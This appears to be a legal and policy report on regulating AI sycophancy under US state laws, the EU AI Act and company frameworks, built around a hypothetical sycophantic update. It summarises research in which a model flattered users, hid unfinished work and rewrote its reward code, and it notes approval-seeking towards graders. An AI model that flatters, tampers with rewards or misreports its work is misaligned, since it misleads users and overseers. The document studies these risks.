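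New York is stricter about timing, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, though the final law doesn't require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The office could perhaps ask for more detail about how developers assess misalignment, but it can't change the statute's definition of catastrophe.

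From January 1, New York will have two AI laws that treat flattery very differently. A single compliment to a teenager could violate one of them, but the other might not require a developer to report anything even if its model flattered everyone in the state.

### The EU Code and harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and the number of users is one factor it considers. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how they can show this. The Code is voluntary, as its chairs say on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but a developer that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

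A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to reduce them and assess the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether in large populations or in people who make high-stakes decisions. They list persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods, and are particularly concerned about long conversations in which people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence".

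Part of this definition describes sycophancy very well. Users often don't notice flattery, and Allan Brooks's delusion built up over weeks of conversation. The word "strategic" is harder to apply, because a sycophantic chatbot pushes people the way they were already going. It reaches a large population without steering it in any one direction. Everyday flattery therefore probably falls outside the definition, though a political group that used a flattering chatbot to win voters' trust and then change their minds would fit it.

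Sycophancy is more likely to qualify as an additional risk. Signatories have to consider risks beyond the four fixed ones, and the Code's examples include risks to "public mental health" and risks from false content. The Code also lists "misalignment with human intent" and the number of people who use the model as possible sources of risk to consider.

To count as systemic, however, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer would say that flattery doesn't qualify, since much smaller models do it. An official could answer that sustaining a convincing mathematical fantasy for a million words takes advanced capabilities, even if praising a business plan doesn't. On that view, reinforcement of delusions among hundreds of millions of users might count as a systemic risk, but the café owner's case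 would not. The AI Office could encourage this reading without new legislation, because signatories must take account of risk information it sends them.

If sycophancy did count, the resulting duties would be the most useful in any frontier-safety regime:

- **Realistic tests.** Evaluations must match the way people are expected to use the model, including the software around it. A developer couldn't rely on API results if its app was more sycophantic, as Klem and Peters found for ChatGPT.
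- **A decision before release.** The developer has to set criteria for acceptable risk and hold back a model that doesn't meet them, although it chooses the criteria.
- **Monitoring.** It must keep watching for the risk after release and reassess the model if things change.

Most of the results would go to the AI Office rather than the public. Incident reporting is also broader than in the US, because the AI Act treats a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, as a serious incident. The teacher's hospitalisation might therefore be reportable if the model led to it.

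| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25; others by designation |
| **Danger** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Four fixed risks, plus others the developer identifies |
| **Testing** | Developer chooses its tests and thresholds | Same as California | Required for each systemic risk; developer sets the limits |
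| **Disclosure** | Public framework and summaries of results | Same as California | Reports to the AI Office, some public summaries |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies | 72 hours | Can include serious harm to one person |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
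| **Everyday flattery** | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |
| **Reinforcing delusions at scale** | Almost certainly outside | Almost certainly outside | Arguable, as a risk to public mental health |

### Company frameworks and system cards

These laws leave so much to developers that the companies' own documents matter. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a safety framework as a document in which a developer specifies dangerous capabilities in advance and explains how test results will affect its decisions about a model. The three largest US developers have disagreed about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

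OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a frontier risk, and the company promised not to release a model that it still rated "high" after adding safeguards. It rated GPT-4o at the low end of "medium" for persuasion. On 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The revised framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec and its limits on political uses instead.

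In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. Because the threshold depends on how well a model can manipulate people, a model that flatters everyone clumsily could easily fall below it.

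Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, but judged that nobody yet understood persuasion well enough to make a commitment about it.

Developers report sycophancy mainly in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. The cards for the 2025 models show three approaches:

- **OpenAI** gave a score. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025 it reported 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. Early measurements of real conversations showed sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.
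- **Anthropic** treated sycophancy as a question of alignment. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it had one model play users in invented scenarios and another grade the conversations. The audit looked for flattery and encouragement of delusions alongside deception and power-seeking.
- **Google** said when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 that the model showed "reduced sycophancy". The announcement gave no figure.

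OpenAI's seemingly reassuring score depends on the test it chose. Klem and Peters tested the later ChatGPT-5.3 in the consumer app, using personal quarrels and a broader definition of sycophancy, and classed more than 80% of the results as sycophantic. A regulator couldn't compare these companies using their own reports.

None of the three tied its results to a score that would stop a release. OpenAI came closest when it promised, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. That promise isn't part of its Preparedness Framework, so California would struggle to enforce it through SB 53.

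### Federal access before release

Separately, a federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

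This is more power over releases than any state has. But the government hasn't published its criteria, and export controls exist to protect national security, so they would be ill-suited to making chatbots give honest feedback on business plans. Even if officials measured sycophancy, customers would probably never see the results.

### Flattery as a sign of deeper misalignment

The best argument for including sycophancy in frontier-safety rules is about oversight of the model more than flattery of customers. A model that tells users what they want to hear may have learned to seek approval more generally. That would be dangerous in a model that reports on its own work, because it would also tell the people checking that work what they want to hear.

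Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested part of this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Helping users and scoring well with the grader (whatever scores a model's answers in training) usually lead to the same answer, so a model's behaviour usually doesn't show which it is aiming for. To separate the two aims, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

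That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek approval from whoever scores it, and that the tendency can grow as training continues. It also suggests good behaviour in tests may not carry over to situations the model classifies as ungraded. But the run included no safety training, so commercial models may behave differently. The study also measured loyalty to a grader, and a grader could reward a model for being blunt with users, so a low sycophancy score wouldn't prove that a model was aligned.

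An older experiment links flattery to worse behaviour more directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with agreeing with a user's politics and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to do so. A model that hadn't been trained on the earlier tasks never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering people reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

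The experiment gives a safety regulator a reason to care about flattery that injures nobody, although the 0.14% rate is small and the researchers designed the tasks to make gaming easy. Sycophancy is also easy to measure and appears in ordinary conversations, whereas a model that hides its behaviour from its developer is difficult to catch. If a model's sycophancy scores suddenly rose between versions, that would be a good reason to examine what else training had changed.

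### The case for keeping catastrophe rules narrow

Opponents of including sycophancy can accept all this and still object that including it would weaken rules built for rare disasters. OpenAI's estimate implies that hundreds of thousands of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If even a small fraction of their conversations became reportable incidents, California's emergency office could receive thousands of reports about chatbots and miss a report of a model that had escaped its developer's control.

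Frontier-safety rules also target the wrong companies for regulating sycophancy. The small companion apps most likely to sell users a chatbot that adores them fall below the computing and revenue thresholds. Lowering the thresholds to include them would impose catastrophic-risk assessments on firms whose models couldn't help anyone build a weapon, and SB 53 was specifically meant to avoid burdening smaller companies.

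The secrecy provisions in frontier-safety rules also suit sycophancy poorly. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, and it exempts incident reports from public-records law. These protections make sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but publishing how often a chatbot flatters people helps no attacker, and people need that information when choosing a chatbot.

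These objections are strong against listing sycophancy as a catastrophic risk, but much weaker against using it as evidence about loss-of-control risk. A regulator could ask developers to include sycophancy results in their loss-of-control assessments without creating a new category of incident or limiting flattery. The EU Code nearly does this already by listing misalignment as a source of risk. Developers would then have to explain bad scores, while consumer law would protect customers.

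### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta used consumer law when he sued over the safety of OpenAI's experimental models. He filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. The front of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names only the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

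The unfair-competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it tested its models in secure conditions under close monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The alleged conduct resembles a breach of SB 53's rule that a developer must follow its published framework. But the unfair-competition law has no computing threshold and isn't limited to catastrophes.

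The nuisance claim concerns danger rather than deception. In California, a public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards puts everyone who depends on connected computers at risk, and that OpenAI could have foreseen the result. If a court agrees, it can order the company to remove the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made former lead-paint manufacturers pay to clean up homes because they had promoted paint they knew was hazardous. Applying that reasoning to how a company runs its experiments would be new.

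Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. The state's allegations remain unproven. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

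The complaint also shows the limits of disclosure rules. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. California's attorney general was suing partly to find out what had happened, a year after the state passed a law meant to make developers more open.

The nuisance theory would be hard to use against sycophancy because flattery harms people one at a time, through a product they chose, whereas a cyberattack can harm people who have never used ChatGPT. The unfair-competition theory would work much better. If OpenAI told the public that it holds back sycophantic models and then released one that had failed the company's own test, California could call the promise misleading, regardless of how much computing power the model had used.

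## One sycophantic model update under each route

Suppose that in September 2027 a large AI developer prepares an update to its general-purpose chatbot. Testers put 1,000 false claims to the new version, and it agrees with 300 of them. The current version agreed with 120. Users who try the update rate it higher, so the developer releases it to adults and teenagers in the US and the EU. It withdraws the update a week later.

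Three users act on bad replies during that week. A man with epilepsy says he can stop his tablets because he hasn't had a seizure for two years. The chatbot agrees, and within days he has a seizure and breaks his hip. It also agrees with a shop owner who says her online sales are exempt from sales tax, and she later pays a $6,000 penalty. A 15-year-old says a handful of caffeine tablets before an exam is harmless. The chatbot agrees, and the teenager takes them and spends the night in hospital.

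Unlike OpenAI, which had no sycophancy test when it released its April 2025 update, the developer in this example has one and releases its update anyway. Most of the statutes passed in 2025 and 2026 will be in force by the time of that release, unless Congress overrides the state ones. In this example, training the model also took more than 10^26 operations and the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the frontier-safety rules apply.

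### Before release

US consumer law doesn't require the developer to run this test, show anyone the result or wait for approval. But once the developer has the result, it can't later say it didn't know.

California's SB 1119 comes closest to imposing a duty at this stage, because it requires a documented risk assessment before an operator releases a "substantially modified" companion chatbot. The developer might argue that a more agreeable tone isn't a substantial modification, or that agreeing about caffeine tablets isn't one of the harms to minors the law covers. If both arguments failed, the 30% result would belong in the assessment, along with what the developer did about it.

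SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments for a substantially modified model, but the developer can leave out the sycophancy score. Under the EU Code, the developer has to consider misalignment as a source of risk, and a rise in the score from 12% to 30% is some evidence of misalignment. The developer would have to withhold the update only if it treated the risk as systemic and the result exceeded its own limit.

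The AI Act's ban on manipulation already applies, but a test of single factual claims provides little evidence of whether the chatbot impairs people's decisions and seriously harms them. In practice, whoever signs off releases at the company decides whether to ship the update.

### At release

New York's flattery ban applies from the first reply to a minor or to anyone whose age the developer hasn't verified. Agreeing with the 15-year-old is sycophancy in the ordinary sense, though the statute doesn't define the term. The ban has no threshold, so the old version of the model, which accepted 12% of false claims, probably broke it too. Going back to that version would reduce violations but not end them.

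Washington's and Oregon's rules for minors fit a sycophantic update less well, because agreement isn't the same as praise and both clauses depend on the company's purpose. Higher user ratings probably don't prove that purpose, though an internal message saying that teenagers stayed longer with the new version might.

Consumer law also applies to whatever the developer says about the update. If the developer promises "more accurate answers" in the release note, its own test suggests otherwise, so a state or an EU consumer authority has a fairly simple case. If the developer promises only a "friendlier personality", the authority has to argue that it misled users by leaving out the test result. The companion statutes and the AI Act require notices telling users they are talking to an AI, but these would do little for any of the three.

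### After the first complaints

The man's daughter complains on the third day. No route requires the developer to withdraw the update at that point. An attorney general can demand documents or ask a judge for a temporary injunction, and the EU's AI Office can order a withdrawal if it finds a breach of the manipulation ban. All of these would probably take longer than a week. The developer withdraws the update voluntarily, as OpenAI did.

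Neither US frontier statute requires an incident report, because three injured users are far from a catastrophe. If the man lives in the EU, the developer may have to report his injury to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls the scope of that duty legally uncertain and favours a purposive reading that keeps regulators informed. On a narrow reading, the developer could argue that the man's decision caused the injury.

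Investigators can do much more after the developer withdraws the update. An attorney general can demand the results of the tests and the user trial, and the record of who approved the release. Other people who took advice from the chatbot that week don't know anything was wrong with it, and no statute clearly requires the developer to tell them.

### After proven injury

The man with epilepsy has the best claim, because he suffered a physical injury and the previous version is an obvious alternative design. The developer's figures also help him prove causation. Of the 300 false claims that the new version accepted, the old version had accepted at most 120, so it would have rejected at least 180, or 60%. That meets the "more likely than not" standard. If the new version's acceptance rate had risen only to 20%, that minimum would have been 40%.

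This figure is an average over test questions, so the plaintiff's expert should also run the plaintiff's own messages through both versions many times. The plaintiff must still persuade a jury that he would have kept taking his tablets if the chatbot had disagreed. In the EU, the revised liability directive could help him obtain the developer's tests.

The shop owner lost only money, so strict product liability won't help her. She would need to bring a consumer claim based on the developer's promises, or have a state seek refunds for customers. The 15-year-old's parents can sue over her injury, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's flattery ban. The frontier statutes don't compensate any of the three.

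A settlement could do more than the damages to change the next release, especially if it copied the long-term duties in Facebook's 2019 settlement.

### The routes compared

In this table, R marks what the text of the law requires, S what a settlement or binding commitment could add, and V what remains voluntary.

| Route | Testing | Disclosure | Liability | Timing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
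| US unfair-practice law | V; S: tests of every update | R: no misleading claims or omissions; S: published scores | R: penalties, refunds | After release, often by years | Consumer chatbots, users of all ages |
| EU consumer and dark-pattern law | V, though it helps show diligence | R: no misleading practices; S: a sycophancy notice | R: fines, consumer remedies | Mostly after release | Traders targeting EU consumers; some rules only for platforms |
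| AI Act manipulation ban | V, but useful in defence; S: regular tests | R: AI notice under a separate article | R: up to 7% of turnover | From release | Significant harm only |
| New York flattery ban | V | V | R: up to $25,000 per violation | From the first banned reply | Minors and users of unproven age |
| California SB 1119 | R: risk assessment and audit | R: results to the auditor | R: liability under the statute | Before release | Companion chatbots, risks to minors |
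| Washington, Oregon and similar laws | V | R: AI notices, crisis protocols | R: state or private suits, depending on the state | From release | Engagement rules protect minors only |
| Product liability and negligence | V, but a failure to test can count as carelessness | R: evidence in a lawsuit | R: damages | After injury | Mainly physical injury |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | R: catastrophic risk; V: sycophancy | R: framework and summaries; V: sycophancy scores | R: state penalties | Before release and after major incidents | Models over 10^26 operations |
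| EU frontier rules | R: systemic risks; V: ordinary sycophancy | R: reports to the AI Office | R: up to 3% of turnover | Before and after release | Usually models over 10^25 operations |

### Could a regulator set a maximum score?

A 15% limit would have allowed the old version and blocked the update. But measured sycophancy depends heavily on how the tester words the question. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that scripts a user's objection and records whether the model gives way. In some scripts the user only objects. In others the user also names a different answer, which raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

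Gupta and colleagues also moved an instruction about answer format from the objection into the question. One model then gave way 19 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. They tested small open models, so the effects may differ in commercial ones. Still, the update's rise was 18 points, so a developer free to word its own test could make the rise disappear from the results.

If the regulator fixed the wording of its test questions, developers would train their models on them. Keeping the questions secret and changing them every year would make this harder. A single score would still hide differences between kinds of sycophancy. *Syco-bench*, a benchmark described in *PARROT* (2025), has separate tests for taking sides, mirroring the user, attribution bias and accepting delusions. Scores on these tests correlate only weakly (below 0.3), so a model could do well on false claims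 and badly with a delusional user.

A developer can also pass by over-correcting and making the chatbot stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether models change their answers when a user, or a source described as reliable, suggests a different one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

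Under a 25% limit on how often a model follows users' suggestions, Opus 5 would pass and Sonnet 5 would fail, though Sonnet 5 was far more willing to accept a good correction. These figures aren't pure sycophancy rates, because on half of the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the user's suggestion was right. Shapira and colleagues also found that instructions to resist users made models less responsive to reliable sources.

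Some methods of reducing sycophancy also make a model more likely to reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), older models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections, while a method that trained the models' reasoning kept acceptance between about 65% and 80%. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that giving way and self-correction rise and fall together when a model has no space to finish reasoning, but not when it can write a full reply. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that several methods improved one at the expense of the other even when researchers trained for both. A rule that only limits sycophancy would reward the cheapest method, which may well be the worst at preserving a model's willingness to accept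 valid corrections.

The right balance also depends on who is using the chatbot. Suppose the old version accepted 70% of valid corrections and the update accepts 90%. Take 1,000 conversations in which a user disputes a correct or incorrect answer:

| Users who are right | Extra false claims accepted | Extra valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 162 | 20 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 90 | 100 |

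The update does much more harm than good in the first group. If both kinds of change matter equally, it does slightly more good than harm in the second group, which might be specialists asking about their own field.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that a warmer tone can make models less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer facing a limit on sycophancy might therefore make its model colder, but there may be a less drastic fix. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested a short instruction telling Gemini models not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs. The instruction reduced the severity of sycophancy by 60.9% in the category where the models were most vulnerable. A regulator would want to check that models with this instruction still accepted valid corrections.

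Testing a model for sycophancy only in English may not protect people who use it in other languages. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) found more sycophancy in Hindi than in English in all four models it tested, especially in advice, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. One model scored about the same on literal Hindi translations of the English prompts as on the originals, so the prompts' cultural content may matter more than their language. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen model gave way mostly in English, a Llama model gave way in every language, and a GPT model mostly held firm. Because the pattern varies by model, a regulator can't apply a standard adjustment for each language.

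An absolute limit therefore looks like a poor legal standard for now. Models also vary widely, from 5% to 56% in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), so any limit would either remove many of them from the market or require little of the best ones.

Requiring developers to explain a worse result is more practical. Before each update, the developer would run a regulator's test on the old and new versions, in its main languages and with full-length replies. It would report how often each version accepted false claims and valid corrections, then justify any clear deterioration. For personal advice, where there may be no correct answer, the regulator could borrow the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, which counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it and its judgement gets worse. The paper also grades severity on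 three levels, so a regulator could treat advice about epilepsy tablets more seriously than praise for a poem.

Under this duty, the developer could still release the update, but it would first have to record in writing that it was accepting 18 more false claims in every hundred because users preferred the new version.

### Who would use the published results

Warning labels might give users little protection. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group's banner also said that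 this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But none of the labels reliably changed how much people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, and it didn't test a numerical score. It is still the most direct evidence available on sycophancy warnings, and it weakens the case for laws that rely on them.

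The warnings did make people slightly less keen to use the chatbot again. Published scores might therefore help through competition, if developers with bad results lose customers. That would help the man with epilepsy only if he had chosen a different chatbot before asking about his tablets.

Enforcers would gain much more, because an attorney general could compare a public record of the two results with the developer's advertising in the first week, without waiting months for a subpoena. The test method has to stay the same, though, because a developer that could change it each time could make almost any trend look good. Georgetown Law (2025) points out that when OpenAI published figures on users in mental distress, it warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones".

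Disclosure could also weaken enforcement. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) says the FTC's proposed statement would let companies avoid a deception charge by repeatedly and clearly disclosing that a system puts other objectives ahead of users' requests. The Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now* urges Congress to go further and offer legal safe harbours to chatbot companies that display a prominent disclaimer. If the results from Ibrahim and colleagues hold up, such a notice would protect the company but barely change the chatbot's influence on the user.

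### Georgetown's menu of remedies

On 3 November 2025, Georgetown Law published a list of 17 interventions against sycophancy. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, who wrote the list, all held senior posts at US consumer-protection agencies. They doubt companies will adopt the measures voluntarily, because some would reduce revenue.

Five weeks later, the 42 Attorneys General put most of the list into their letter to AI companies, in places almost word for word. They left out a request for research on whether long conversations and memory make sycophancy worse, which is a pity given how slowly delusions can build up. The main items, with the routes that could impose them, are:

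| Intervention | Route that could impose it |
|---|---|
| Recall a chatbot if the company can't stop dangerous sycophancy | AI Office order after a breach of the manipulation ban; US court order; settlement |
| Stop making money from minors' data | Privacy law in part; settlement |
| Separate revenue from safety decisions, name responsible executives, record approvals and link pay to safety | Settlement |
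| Protect staff who report dangers | SB 53 for catastrophic risks; settlement for sycophancy |
| Independent audits and child-safety assessments | SB 1119 for minors; Digital Services Act for designated services; settlement for others |
| Publish research on memory, session length and training rewards | Settlement; investigators can demand the research but may not publish it |
| Log incidents, fixes and complaints publicly | Settlement; frontier laws mostly send reports to officials |
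| Notify users exposed to harmful replies | Settlement or court order |
| Publish sycophancy results before each release | Settlement; if a company promises it voluntarily, consumer law can enforce the promise |

Settlements appear in every row because the parties can agree to almost anything, including measures no legislature has passed. But a state must first build a case strong enough to make the company negotiate.

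Direct notices to users would have helped most with the invented update. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) develops the idea, using the period-tracking app Flo as a model. The US government made Flo tell its users that it had shared their health information with companies such as Facebook and Google. A similar notice could show each user which replies came from the faulty version. It might come too late for the man with epilepsy, but perhaps not for someone else who had stopped taking tablets that week. A specific notice might also work better than a general banner, though nobody seems to have tested one on sycophancy.

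### Consumer law, frontier rules or both

Meyer makes the most forceful case for consumer enforcement. She compares AI companies to tobacco companies and thinks courts should focus on what executives knew and when. One of her examples is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a safety team 20% of its computing power. She cites New Yorker reporting that the team got 1% or 2%. Courts can judge a broken promise like that without understanding how a model works.

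In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that long-standing consumer law already covers dark patterns. He distrusts new technology statutes because he thinks they tend to be brittle and protect established companies from competition. On that view, states should sue over the sycophantic update under existing law rather than pass new bans on flattery.

The tobacco comparison is vulnerable because the evidence on chatbots is much more mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic chatbot still improved people's accuracy on average. The paper also found little evidence that market forces make sycophancy more distorting. The chatbot brought people's choices closer together, but a more sycophantic version did so less. A state could therefore accept that chatbots are useful and still object to an update that made one worse. The harder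 objection to relying on consumer law is that it acts late. In the invented case, all three users had acted on the chatbot's bad replies within a week.

No one appears to have published an argument for making frontier-safety law the main route against sycophancy. The best support for it is evidence that flattery can be a sign of deeper misalignment, which would make the jump from 12% to 30% a warning about the whole update. Coverage is the main problem. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* found less sycophancy in more capable models, so rules limited to the most capable models would miss many of the most sycophantic ones.

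Others want to combine approaches. Kevin Frazier, introducing an episode of Lawfare's podcast on AI policy, describes aligning models as one part of the puzzle and studying how people use them as another. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) offers a fuller proposal and compares Australia's online safety code, the first New York and California companion laws, and OpenAI's own policies. It found that Australia's code was strong on age limits, content controls and accountability but weaker on unhealthy relationships with chatbots, while OpenAI's policies were strong on relationships and weak on accountability.

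Fraser and colleagues want future laws to combine all of these and add a general duty of care, because a list of specific harms will always miss some. Such a duty could cover the invented update without proof that it was manipulative, catastrophic or designed to addict teenagers. But it would be hard to follow, because the developer couldn't know in advance whether a model that accepted 12% of false claims met the duty, and might find out only when a court ruled in a case over the man's broken hip.
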